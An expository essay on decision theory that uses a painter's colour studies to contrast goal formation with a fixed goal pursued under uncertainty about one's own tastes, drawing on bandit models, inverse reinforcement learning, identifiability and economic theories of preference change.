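# Telling emergent goals apart from a fixed goal pursued under self-uncertainty

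## What are the two explanations of exploratory creative work?

People often begin a piece of work without knowing what they want from it, and by the end they know quite well. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose given what they want and believe, can explain this in two ways. The person may have had one goal throughout and learned what would satisfy it, or she may have developed a goal that she didn't have at the start. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on parts of the problem of telling the two explanations apart, mostly under other names.

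A painter makes 24 small studies over six weeks without a plan, some in vivid colour and some muted. In the first fortnight she makes four of each. In the next she makes six vivid and two muted, and in the last all eight are vivid. She keeps ten of the 24, nine of them vivid, and paints over the rest. By now she is sure she wants to make vivid work, and she would turn down a commission for anything else.

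One explanation is the discovery model, in which the painter already had a goal on the first morning, which was to make whatever she would like best. Her tastes, meaning how much she values an outcome once she has fully experienced it, already favoured vivid work. But she had self-uncertainty, meaning that she could only have given probabilities about her own tastes. Her goal was higher-order because it referred to those tastes without specifying them, and she made the studies to find out what they were. Someone who tries an oyster at forty and loves it may reasonably think that she would have loved it at thirty, and on this view the painter is in the same position about colour.

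The goal-formation model denies that there was anything of the kind to find. When she started, no goal of hers would have been better served by a vivid picture than by a muted one, and making the pictures produced the goal. She got used to strong colour, a study on the wall set the standard for the next one, and after some weeks she wanted vivid work. Had the shop run out of red in the first week, she might now be just as sure about muted work, and she would be making no mistake. On the discovery model she would be making one, because she would have settled for something she likes less. (There is also a position in between, on which the aim of making what she will like best stays put while experience creates the liking, and goal formation itself comes in several kinds.)

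Philosophers similarly distinguish between preferences that follow from information and basic preferences, which rest on no others. If the painter learns that one brand of red fades, she will start to prefer another brand, but she will still want lasting colour. Change in basic preferences is a central topic of Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2024). The discovery model treats her turn to vivid work as a change like the switch of brands, except that the fact she learned was about herself.

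### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A reward function r(s, a) gives a number for how good it is for the agent to take action a in state s. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Roughly, the reward function describes what the agent wants, and the policy describes what it does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work by economists and computer scientists who infer the reward function from the policy. Both groups model choice over time as a Markov decision process, which also includes the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next and a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A rational agent in this model picks the policy with the highest expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + βr(s₁, a₁) + β²r(s₂, a₂) + ….

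Rawat and Rust note that a model of someone who learns about rewards from her own choices needs a state that includes her current beliefs about those rewards. The painter's state therefore includes her beliefs as well as her canvases and paint. Her visible behaviour can then change from week to week while her reward function and policy stay fixed. The same policy, applied to different beliefs, yields four studies of each kind in the first fortnight and eight of one kind and none of the other in the last. An onlooker sees her studies but not her beliefs.

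Those beliefs change by Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. To take made-up figures, suppose the painter begins with even odds on whether she would like vivid or muted work best, and that a finished vivid study will delight her with probability 0.8 if her taste is for vivid work and 0.4 if it is for muted. If she finishes one and it delights her, her probability for vivid becomes (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), which is two thirds. Each such delight doubles the odds, so a second raises the probability to four fifths, and seven in a row bring the odds to 128 to 1, or a little over 99 per cent. A disappointment has probability 0.2 if her taste is for vivid work and 0.6 if it is for muted, so it would cut the odds to a third of their previous value. She can go from having no idea to near certainty in this way without any change in her tastes.

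Her situation then resembles a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options of unknown worth. The name comes from slot machines, and the options are called arms. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) give each arm its own fixed distribution of rewards, which the player does not know. On every round she picks an arm and receives a draw from its distribution, trying to make her total reward as large as possible. Her regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of the arm she picked. If vivid studies are worth eight to the painter on average and muted ones five, her six muted studies add 18 to her regret. It would be odd to call those six a mistake, since she could have been sure of avoiding them only by already knowing what she was trying to find out. *Distinct motivations to seek out information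 in healthy individuals and problem gamblers*, a psychological study, gives the everyday example of a person who wants the best restaurant in town and may have to try them all, including some that serve unpleasant dinners.

The discovery model is a standard bandit problem in which the payoffs are the painter's own likings. The value of each arm does not depend on how often it is pulled, whereas in the goal-formation model it does.

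### Inferring the reward from the behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy, given a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

Since nobody behaves with perfect consistency, many versions assume that the agent takes better actions more often. In the usual formula, the difference in value between two actions, on a suitable scale, equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An action that she takes three times as often as another is therefore better by ln 3, about 1.1. The formula puts vivid ahead by 1.1 when applied to all 24 studies, which split 18 to six, but gives zero, meaning indifference, for the first fortnight alone. Zero is badly wrong about her tastes if the discovery model is right, because she already had a preference and had not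 found it yet. If the goal-formation model is right, it may describe her accurately in that fortnight.

The word "value" can also mislead, because in the formula it means the reward now plus the discounted worth of what comes later. For a learner, what comes later includes the use of what she has learned. A muted study she makes to rule out muted work therefore counts exactly as much as one she makes because she likes it.

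Two groups at Berkeley have studied this difficulty. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes nearly optimal behaviour, while a film-viewer may sample several genres before she decides that she enjoys thrillers most. Chan and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps someone organise a desk. If the owner is still trying out arrangements and the robot assumes she is choosing optimally, it will infer the wrong preferences. They use the term "inverse bandit" for the problem of inferring the value of each arm from the player's choices alone, without seeing her rewards. Both papers improve on the assumption that people already know what they like. However, both also assume that a true reward exists from the start and that the person learns it. This assumption is the discovery model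 itself, so the papers can offer no evidence for that model.

### What the data could settle

Whether the painter's record can decide between the two explanations is a question about identifiability. Dufour and Hsiao's economics dictionary entry *identification* (2008) gives the standard definitions. A structure is a fully specified account of how the data arise, and two structures are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to (almost) every possible set of data. A model is identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. A single feature is identifiable if it is the same in any two observationally equivalent structures. The last definition is the useful one here because we only need to know whether a standing goal governed the six weeks, not the painter's whole psychology.

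Rewards by themselves are already hard to infer from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that a reward function giving every action the same number makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any record of behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a less trivial family, in which βh(s′) − h(s) is added to the reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′, where h can be any function of the state. Over a whole run, the additions cancel in pairs and leave only −h(s₀), which depends on where the agent began and not on anything she does afterwards, so her best policy stays the same. A painter who takes pleasure in a picture as it progresses and another who takes it all when the picture is done could therefore behave identically.

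*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely how this ambiguity depends on the data. It treats a source of data as a function from reward functions to observations. Two reward functions that yield the same observations belong to the same group, and no amount of data from that source can separate them, though another source might. The ambiguity does not matter if every reward function in the group leads to the same answer for the purpose at hand. For example, a shopkeeper who only wants to know which paints the painter will buy next month probably does not need to know the painter's goals. The paper's theorems concern fixed reward functions, whereas the two explanations of the painter's work disagree about whether her reward was fixed, but the definitions carry over easily to whole models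 of the painter.

The painter's record is one sequence of 24 choices. That sequence may be more likely under one model than the other, but it can't show how often a painter who began the same way would have ended somewhere else. The records of a thousand painters would show those frequencies, but they would help tell the models apart only if the two models predict different frequencies.

An experimenter can change the conditions, for instance by locking away the vivid paints for the first fortnight, and see where the painter ends up. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) supports this approach with a theorem. If two agents have the same reward function but differ enough in how their actions lead to outcomes, or in how heavily they discount the future, their two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The theorem requires the reward function to be the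 same in both cases. If the painter's circumstances help to form her goal, changing them also changes the reward, and the theorem no longer applies.

Another kind of data comes from an artist's choices between menus, which are sets of options she will choose from later. Before she starts, she might have to choose between a studio with every colour and a cheaper one with only greys and browns. How much she would pay for the fuller studio is evidence about what she expects to learn about herself or to become, and a list of her finished studies doesn't include this evidence.

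### Chance and the love of novelty

Whether she was acting at random is a separate question. A painter who tossed a fair coin before each study would get eight vivid ones in the last fortnight only once in 256 times, so chance is a poor explanation of this record. But some randomness is part of learning. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, a brain-imaging study, starts from evidence that people combine directed exploration, in which the relative uncertainty of the options steers the choice between them, with random exploration, in which choices vary more when total uncertainty is high. A haphazard first fortnight is therefore not evidence that she lacked a goal.

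She might also simply enjoy novelty, which would be a fixed and known taste, and psychologists have found ways to detect it. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* reports a task in which people picked apples from three trees, having first seen three sample apples from some trees, one from others and none from the rest. A novelty bonus applies only to a tree without samples, so it makes people choose that tree more often, an effect that other kinds of exploration don't produce to the same degree. *Novelty is not surprise* reports an experiment on sequences of decisions, in which novelty-seeking explained people's behaviour better than either random exploration or a search for uncertain outcomes. Novelty-seekers chose less visited states even when they knew where the next step would take them. A painter who sought novelty should have left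 vivid work once it grew familiar. This painter did the opposite, which counts against the explanation unless each vivid study was new to her in some other way.

Two explanations remain after chance and novelty are set aside, because under both she chooses for a reason and ends up making vivid work. A system that infers rewards from her behaviour, such as an assistant that orders her paints and suggests her next subject, needs to know which is right, because it must treat the early studies either as evidence of a taste she already had or as part of what produced one. If she already had the taste, showing her more colours helps her find it, but if the work forms the goal, the system's choice of what to show her also changes what she ends up wanting.

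## How does a fixed goal produce exploration when tastes are unknown?

The discovery model represents the painter's tastes by a fixed parameter θ. She starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each value of θ she thinks possible, and updates it after every studio session. Her policy maximises her expected total satisfaction, averaged over the values of θ that are still possible.

Chan and colleagues set up their bandit problem this way, with a single random draw fixing θ before the first round. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, give an economic version in which an agent, Alice, learns which fruits she likes. They assume as an axiom that her true utility function stays the same over time, so only her beliefs about it can change.

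### Beliefs as part of the state

The painter's state has to include her beliefs because the right choice depends on her past. Two painters with identical studios and the same number of sessions left should choose differently if one has just had a delightful vivid session and the other a dismal one. In the terms of *Knowledge is reward* (2021), the optimal policy is not Markov with respect to the outward state, which means that the best choice depends on the past even when we know the present outward state. The policy becomes Markov once the state includes the agent's belief.

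Learning then becomes an ordinary decision problem. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that learning as well as possible in an unknown environment is equivalent to solving a larger Markov decision process, usually called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which each state pairs an outward state with a belief. Much of this work concerns uncertainty about how the world responds to actions, but *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also treats reward probabilities as unknown parameters, and the painter's tastes are parameters of this kind.

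### Ten sessions in the studio

Suppose the painter knows that a muted session is worth 0.6 to her. A vivid session is worth 1 if vivid work suits her and 0 if it doesn't. She thinks the two are equally likely, and one vivid session will show her which is true. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, call this kind of problem a one-armed bandit, because the payoff of the other arm, here muted work, is known and fixed.

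She has ten sessions. If she always paints muted pictures, she gets 6.0. If she starts with a vivid one, there is a 50% chance that it suits her, and she carries on and gets 10. Otherwise, she gets nothing from the first session and goes back to muted work for the other nine, which gives her 5.4. The average is 7.7, so she should try vivid work. With only one session left, she should paint a muted picture, because it would give her 0.6, while a vivid one would give her 0.5 on average.

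The same answer comes out of the belief-state formulation. Write V(n, p) for the most she can expect from n remaining sessions when p is her probability that vivid work suits her. V(n, p) is the larger of these two numbers:

- muted next: 0.6 + V(n − 1, p)
- vivid next: p + p V(n − 1, 1) + (1 − p) V(n − 1, 0)

A muted session leaves p unchanged, and a vivid one moves it to 1 or 0. Once she knows, V(n, 1) is n and V(n, 0) is 0.6n. With ten sessions and even odds, the equation gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5.4, which is again 7.7. This is a Bellman equation, in which the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it.

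The painter's goal was the same in all ten sessions, and she chose vivid work in the first even though she expected to enjoy it less than muted work. Someone who inferred her preferences from her choices would wrongly conclude that she preferred vivid work in the first session and, half the time, that she had changed her mind by the second.

Trying a vivid picture in the first session lowers her expected result there by 0.1, but she learns which style to use in the other nine. She will paint vivid pictures if they suit her and muted ones if they don't, so she can expect 0.8 in each of those sessions instead of 0.6. Nine gains of 0.2, less the 0.1, make 1.7, the difference between 7.7 and 6.0. Decision theorists call the improvement that knowledge brings to later choices the value of information. If someone could tell her what her tastes were before she began, she could expect 8.0, so the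 information is worth 2.0 to her. Finding out for herself gains her 0.3 less than that, because there is a half chance that the vivid picture won't suit her and she will miss the 0.6 she would have got from a muted one.

The painter doesn't need to enjoy learning to explore. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) again includes beliefs in the state, but also uses them to define an intrinsic reward, an extra reward for exploring. Such a reward would give the painter a second goal, whereas in the example she explores only because she wants satisfaction.

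### What the model predicts

The clearest prediction is that people will sometimes choose an option that looks worse to them. *Learning from Experience, Simply* (Lin, Zhang and Hauser, 2014) describes new parents who buy a brand of nappy that isn't their current favourite so that they can choose better later. A myopic learner, by contrast, updates her beliefs after each session but always picks what looks best at the moment. In the painter's position, she would start with muted work, learn nothing from it, and never try the vivid paints.

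Exploration should also become less attractive as the end approaches. With n sessions left, trying vivid work gains 0.2n − 0.3 on average, which is positive for two sessions or more and negative for one. She should try it only if the probability that it suits her is above 0.6 / (0.4n + 0.6), which is about 13 per cent with ten sessions left, 23 with five, 43 with two and 60 with one. Each session of delay reduces the average gain by 0.2, so if vivid work is worth trying at all, she should try it at once.

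Finally, once muted work is the right choice, she should stick with it. She learns nothing from a muted session and has less time left afterwards, so muted work will still be the right choice tomorrow. *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) proves that a player who rightly takes the known arm once should keep taking it. The proof covers a wide class of ways of weighting the future, including a fixed number of equally important rounds and steady discounting.

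The predictions still hold when the evidence is less decisive, but a trial is then worthwhile only if she has more time left. Suppose that a vivid session either succeeds, worth 1, or fails, worth 0, and that she initially thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her expectation for the first session is still 0.5, but a success only raises it to two thirds and a failure only lowers it to one third. With three sessions left, trying vivid work and then choosing optimally yields 1.78 on average, slightly less than the 1.8 she gets from muted work. With four left, it yields 2.43 against 2.4. She therefore needs four sessions to justify a trial, compared with two when a single session settled everything.

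People probably don't solve such equations in their heads. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation unless there are only a few unknown parameters, and Lin and colleagues point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of brands. They propose that shoppers instead use an index strategy, scoring each brand separately and buying the one with the highest score. For the painter, a suitable score for untried vivid work is the guaranteed payoff per session that would make her indifferent between accepting it and trying vivid work. With even odds and a first session that settles the question, the score is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of sessions left. The score is 0.91 with ten sessions left and 0.5 with one, so it starts above the 0.6 of muted work and ends below it.

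When Lin and colleagues fitted such models to records of nappy purchases, the index strategy did as well as an approximate solution of the full problem and better than myopic learning. This is some evidence that ordinary shoppers look ahead when they experiment. However, all the strategies they compared assume that a brand's average quality is fixed and that the shopper discovers it, so we can't use the result to determine whether tastes form.

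### Why a learner may never find what she would like best

A rational learner can stop before she has found her favourite. Suppose the painter thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that vivid work would suit her. Over ten sessions, trying it would yield 5.86 on average, while staying with muted work would yield 6.0, so she is right to stay with muted work. If ten painters are in this position and their estimates are accurate, on average one of them would have loved vivid work and got 10 from it, but she never finds out, even though her reasoning was correct.

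If each session counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, she should try vivid work only if its chance of suiting her is above 13 per cent, even with endless sessions. That is the same threshold as for ten equally weighted sessions. Delaney and colleagues cite a general result by Brezzi and Lai (2000) that discounting leaves learning in a multi-armed bandit incomplete.

Trying something once may not be enough either. In the version with gradual evidence, suppose vivid sessions would in fact succeed 80 per cent of the time. With four sessions left, she rightly tries one, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it fails. If it does, her best policy is to paint muted pictures for the remaining three sessions, although vivid ones would have been better.

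In the model of Delaney and colleagues, Alice's problem is similar, except that trying a fruit also costs money. She learns exactly how much she likes a fruit as soon as she eats a minimum amount of it, but she could always spend the money on something whose value she already knows, such as bread. Delaney and colleagues show that she will leave some tastes undiscovered, and that this is more likely if she is poor, impatient, averse to risk or short-lived. It is also more likely for goods that are rare, expensive or available only in large quantities, and for those she expects to dislike. One of the three economists avoided celeriac for years because she expected to dislike it, but liked it when she finally tried it.

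The errors that remain are mostly pessimistic. Someone who expects too much from a fruit will buy it and be disappointed, while someone who expects too little leaves it on the shelf and keeps her mistaken belief. Alice's choices therefore settle down in time, but not necessarily on what she likes best. Delaney and colleagues found the same bias in an online experiment, where people seemed to explore on purpose but made more mistakes than the theory predicts. (Other theorists have supplied axioms for learning by consuming.)

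On the discovery model, a stable habit is weak evidence that a person knows her tastes. A painter who does ten muted sessions in a row may know that vivid work doesn't suit her, or she may still think there is a 10 per cent chance that it does.

### Stigler and Becker on stable tastes

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) defend fixed tastes on a much larger scale. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people, and that changes in prices and incomes explain what look like changes of taste. They take the title, Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that there is nothing to dispute because everyone's tastes are the same, though most people take it to mean that argument ends when tastes differ. Stigler and Becker compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, and apply their idea to addiction, custom,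 advertising and fashion.

Music is a hard case for Stigler and Becker. The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They reply that the listener values music appreciation, which he produces himself. Its quantity is M(t, S), where t is the time he spends on music and S is his skill as a listener. This skill grows with education and past appreciation, and they call such a stock "consumption capital". As his skill grows, he needs less time to produce the same amount of appreciation, so he consumes more of it, just as he would buy more bread if bread got cheaper. His utility function U(M, Z), where Z is everything else he consumes, does not change.

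Listening now also makes later listening more productive, so part of the time a beginner spends on music is an investment. Stigler and Becker write the full cost of one more unit of appreciation as w/m − A, where w is the value of an hour, m is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the time he will save later. A tends to shrink as he gets older, because he has fewer years left to use the skill. His appreciation may rise even while his hours at concerts fall, since a practised listener gets more out of each hour. His hours are more likely to rise if his demand for appreciation responds strongly to its cost.

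Improving with practice differs from uncertainty about taste, although both can lead someone to begin with an activity that is less rewarding at first. Suppose another painter knows that her first vivid session will be worth 0.3, and that each further one will be worth 0.1 more, up to a maximum of 1, as she learns to handle strong colour. Each muted session is still worth 0.6. Ten vivid sessions yield 7.2, compared with 6 for muted work, so she should choose vivid work from the start if she has time for ten sessions, but not if she has time for fewer than seven. Like the painter who is unsure of her tastes, she starts with something that looks worse and has less reason to do so when time is short, but she already knows what each session will be worth. A friend who knew the uncertain painter's tastes could spare her the experiment by telling her the answer, but the second painter would still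 need to practise.

Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, likewise treats uncertainty about one's own preferences separately from the work of Stigler and Becker. He quotes the economist James Mirrlees, who thought that not knowing what a visit to the Taj Mahal will be like is no evidence that a person lacks firm preferences. This is the discovery model, whereas Stigler and Becker's account of music is closer to the intermediate position on the painter, in which the aim stays the same while experience creates the liking. In their account, an hour of music becomes more valuable to the listener but a unit of appreciation does not, so whether taste changes depends on whether we mean a taste for music or for appreciation. In philosophy, *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* treats new information with fixed fundamental desires as just one way to model a change of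 preference.

Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they defend it as a research method. In their view, an economist who explains a change in behaviour by a change in taste has no further explanation to offer and leaves the problem to another discipline. If she assumes that tastes are stable, she has to keep looking for a change in costs or incomes, and what she finds may lead to further predictions. Becker and Robert Michael had argued earlier that without a good theory of how preferences form, a model that lets preferences change can explain any observation and offers no insight.

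Jacobs replies that stable preferences can explain any observation too. Circumstances are never exactly the same twice, so a sufficiently complicated fixed utility function will fit any sequence of choices after the fact. If no visible circumstance explains a choice, the economist can appeal to a hidden one, and Jacobs gives Stigler and Becker's human capital as a prime example. He quotes Tyler Cowen's complaint that saying listening changes what music can do for us may be just as arbitrary as saying it changes our taste for music. Joel Sobel objects that the modeller is free to choose the amount of capital, how it produces satisfaction and even what the person ultimately consumes.

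I think the objection succeeds against the general thesis but not against every model built on it. Stigler and Becker's account of music makes claims about hours, age and costs that could turn out false. Whatever prior we give the painter, the ten-session example allows only three of the 1,024 possible sequences of vivid and muted sessions: all muted, all vivid, or one vivid followed by nine muted. The painter with the 24 studies made muted ones after vivid ones and then returned to vivid work. By Berry and Fristedt's result, she should not have returned if she already knew what muted work was worth to her. To fit her record, the discovery model needs a further assumption, such as that she was unsure about both kinds of work or that her circumstances varied from day to day. Each such assumption makes the model harder to refute because it lets the model fit more records.

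## What does it mean for a goal to form along the way?

The painter went back and forth between vivid and muted work before she settled, which the simplest discovery model has trouble explaining. It is less surprising if her goal was still forming. But saying that her goal emerged combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The claim about taste is that before she painted, there was no fact about which pictures she would end up liking best. The claim about direction is that no single goal governed the work from the first study to the last.

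A taste that experience creates may still be predictable. If θ(h) is the taste the painter would have after a history h of studies, then in the discovery model θ(h) is the same for every history. If experience forms her taste, θ(h) depends on the history, so six weeks of strong colour would leave her with one taste and six weeks of greys with another. A friend who knew her well might predict both results on the first morning, but he still couldn't tell her which pictures she would like best, since that would depend on which ones she made.

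Whether one goal governed the work depends on why she made each study. A goal governs a choice if she makes the choice because of how it serves the goal, and not merely if the result happens to satisfy the goal. Combining the answers to the two questions gives four cases.

| | One goal governs the whole process | No standing goal governs it |
|---|---|---|
| **Her taste is there beforehand** | *Discovery model.* Vivid pictures would have pleased her most all along, and she makes the studies to find this out. | *Drift.* Vivid pictures would have pleased her most all along, but she is only filling her evenings and does more of whatever went well. |
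| **Experience creates the taste she ends with** | *Fixed-aim formation model.* She wants throughout to make what she will like best, and weeks of strong colour make her like strong colour. | *Goal-formation model.* She starts with no aim that a vivid picture would serve better than a muted one, and making vivid pictures gives her one. |

Drift is probably the least familiar of these. Someone may rent a flat because it is cheap and realise years later that no other neighbourhood would have suited her so well. The drifting painter comes to vivid work in much the same way, and from outside she looks like the discovering painter. But if a friend revealed to each of them on the first morning that vivid work would suit her best, the discovering painter could stop experimenting, while the drifting painter would have no particular reason to act on the news.

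Suppose the shop had run out of red and both painters had ended up with muted work. Each would have missed out on pictures she would have liked more, but only the discovering painter would have failed at something she was trying to do. In the fixed-aim formation model, the painter would have come to love muted work and fully achieved her aim.

New information can change what someone wants, rather than help them discover what they already wanted. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses interest in social events after a letter brings news of a death. Nothing he already wanted makes the news a reason to stop enjoying parties. They call basic preferences fundamental, and count gaining, losing or reversing one as a fundamental change. An exhibition of vivid pictures could therefore show the painter how to get an effect she already wanted, or it could lead her to want an effect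 that had never mattered to her.

### Habit

The economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, model how past choices can strengthen a taste. They write a person's utility at any moment as u(y, c, S), where c is her consumption of some good, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is a stock of her past consumption of the good. If she spends nothing on changing the stock directly, it changes at the rate c − δS, so the contribution of past consumption to S fades at the rate δ. They call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. Their examples include work, music and religion as well as cocaine.

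For a habit to take hold, past consumption must make further consumption more rewarding. This isn't enough, because a person who looks ahead also considers the effect on her future. Near a steady level of consumption, the condition is (σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss. Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, and δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption, called the stock, fade. α_cs measures how much the stock raises the benefit of consuming more, and −α_ss measures how quickly each addition to the stock becomes less beneficial or more harmful. Habits therefore take hold more easily in impatient people and where the effects of past consumption fade fast.

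If the habit is strong enough, the steady level becomes unstable. Someone who starts a little above it consumes more and more, and someone who starts a little below it eventually stops. Suppose a muted session is worth 0.6 to the painter and a vivid one is worth 0.2 + 0.4S, where S is her familiarity with strong colour. Her familiarity halves after each session, and a vivid session then adds 1. If she starts at 1.2 and always picks what appeals more at the moment, her vivid sessions are worth 0.68, 0.84, 0.92, rising towards 1. If she starts at 0.8, a vivid session is worth 0.52, less than a muted one, so she picks muted work. Her familiarity then fades, and the worth of a vivid session falls towards 0.2. If she started at 1.2 but had no red paint for her first session, her familiarity would drop to 0.6, and she would paint muted pictures from then on.

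This looks like goal formation, yet Becker and Murphy insist that preferences are stable, meaning that the function u never changes and the consumer foresees how her habits will affect her. A painter with such foresight would behave differently at 0.8. With only two sessions left, she could get 0.52 + 0.76 = 1.28 from vivid work and 1.2 from muted work, so she would cultivate the habit on purpose. She belongs in the fixed-aim formation model. The painter who follows whatever appeals to her in the moment is just as susceptible to habit, but she fits the goal-formation model better because she never chooses a study for the taste it will give her.

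Becker and Murphy can extend their theory to cover her, because it sets no limit on how heavily people discount the future. With extreme discounting, though, "stable preferences" means only that the same formula describes her at every moment. She need not have that formula, or anything like it, as a goal.

There is some evidence that people manage their habits. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds earlier support for the theory very fragile, but tests it anew using cigarette tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought into force. Smoking fell when states announced the rises. A smoker who cuts down before the price goes up seems to expect that smoking now will make them crave cigarettes later.

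### New considerations and unfinished work

Sometimes a person starts to care about a feature that she already knew was there. A casual wine drinker may know how acidic and oaky a wine is but still choose by colour and price. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) represents each option by its position on several dimensions. Only some of these are "motivationally salient", meaning that they affect what she prefers. If M is the set of salient dimensions, the value of an option x is the sum of vⱼ(xⱼ) over the dimensions j in M, where vⱼ(xⱼ) is the value she gives to the option's position on dimension j.

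Suppose the painter judges her studies by likeness and harmony. A muted study scores 4 on each and a vivid one scores 3 and 2, so she prefers the muted one by 8 to 5. She doesn't yet care about intensity, on which the muted study would score 1 and the vivid one 6. If she starts to care about it, she will prefer the vivid one by 11 to 9, although she has learned nothing new about either picture. Dietrich and List mention a change in the opposite direction, in which a poor person becomes rich and stops caring about poverty while remembering all the facts about it.

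Dietrich and List derive the sum from two axioms. First, she must be indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension. Second, a newly salient dimension can change her preference between two options only if they differ on it. (The official version of the second axiom is slightly weaker, and the derivation requires at least three dimensions that could each sway her alone.) They allow two interpretations. If psychologists can identify salient dimensions independently of choices, the axioms are testable claims. Otherwise, the axioms are instructions for describing the person, and a choice that seems to break them shows only that the modeller listed the wrong dimensions.

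Strohmaier and Messerli, discussing a later version of the theory, doubt that such a change is fundamental, because it still depends on a fixed ranking of considerations. In the example, how much the painter would value intensity was already settled before intensity moved her. If every route through the six weeks would have made intensity salient, she arguably drifted into what suited her. If only some routes would have, her experience did more to shape her goal, and the goal-formation model fits better.

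Work already done can also make a taste harder to change. Dietrich (2012), in *Modelling change in individual characteristics*, notes that Becker's theory does not specify exactly how past consumption changes taste, and analyses a linear rule. If a person has a taste s, entrenched with strength x, and an experience attracts her to a taste s′ with strength x′, her new taste is (xs + x′s′)/(x + x′), entrenched with strength x + x′.

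The painter's taste can be measured from 0 for muted to 1 for vivid. If she starts at 0.5 with strength 4, and each study pulls her towards its own kind with strength 1, she is still at 0.5 after the first fortnight, then reaches 0.6 after the second and about 0.71 after the third. A vivid study on the first day would have moved her by 0.1, but a vivid 25th study would move her by 0.01. Under this rule, the same 24 studies in any order would leave her with the same taste. Dietrich's framework also covers Bayesian belief revision, with beliefs in place of tastes, so smaller and smaller changes don't show whether someone is learning or being formed.

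Strohmaier and Messerli use "commitment" to mean how firmly a person holds a preference, as distinct from how strong the preference is. In their example, two medical students, Doyle and Paris, equally prefer medicine to physics and go through the same distressing death of a patient. The experience has an intensity of 7, which exceeds Doyle's commitment of 6 but not Paris's of 8, so he switches to physics and she stays in medicine. If the painter's commitment to vivid work grew with her series, one bad afternoon might make her give up vivid work in the third week but not in the sixth. Commitment explains a goal's persistence better than its origin. The account would also be hard to test, since researchers would have to measure an experience's intensity independently of whether it changed the person's preferences.

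An artist can also stick to an unfinished work without forming a new fundamental preference. If the left half of a canvas is bright red, a painter who has always wanted harmonious pictures has good reason to use strong colour on the right. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that having an intention often makes it rational not to reopen a question, so she could also continue a series she had decided to paint even if her desires never changed. She has a new goal if she comes to want the series finished for its own sake, and would pass up a more harmonious picture that meant abandoning it.

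### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the philosopher Richard Bradley sorts explanations of preference change by what they hold fixed. The paper examines Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are fixed and universal, which it calls Becker's thesis. Suppose the painter values a muted study at 7 and a vivid one at 10 if its colours harmonise or 2 if they clash. She thinks both outcomes equally likely, so the vivid study has an expected value of 6 and she prefers the muted one. Her preference could reverse in three ways.

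In classical conditioning, only her information changes, while her prior beliefs and fundamental desires stay fixed. If she learns for certain that a glaze prevents clashes, the value she assigns to vivid work rises to 10.

Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also lets her prior beliefs change while her fundamental desires stay fixed. After an evening looking over her studies in poor light, she may put the chance of harmony at 0.7 without having learned any fact she could state. Vivid work now averages 7.6.

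In generalised conditioning, her information, her prior beliefs and her fundamental desires can all change. She may still expect a clash half the time, but if she has begun to enjoy clashes and values one at 6, vivid work averages 8. A rule then adjusts her other attitudes to fit this new liking, leaving unchanged what she believes and wants on the supposition that the colours clash.

Becker's thesis requires an agent's fundamental desires to stay fixed, which rules out generalised conditioning. Bradley, whom Strohmaier and Messerli quote, is sceptical because an economist who keeps tastes constant has to suppose changes in underlying beliefs, and these suppositions may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace and no better constrained by evidence. Strohmaier and Messerli add that the thesis is no more general than its rival, because a model that lets preferences change usually includes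 the stable-preference model as a special case. Stigler and Becker can still claim simplicity, but their account becomes less simple whenever they have to introduce a hidden commodity or belief.

Bradley's distinction bears on whether one goal governs the work, and much less on whether the taste was there beforehand. If the painter's fundamental desire is to make what she will like best, classical conditioning can represent both the discovery model, in which she learns what her taste is, and the fixed-aim formation model, in which she learns what her taste is becoming. It can't represent the goal-formation model, in which her fundamental desire is new. So someone could accept Becker's thesis about the painter's goal and still hold that the six weeks created her liking for vivid work.

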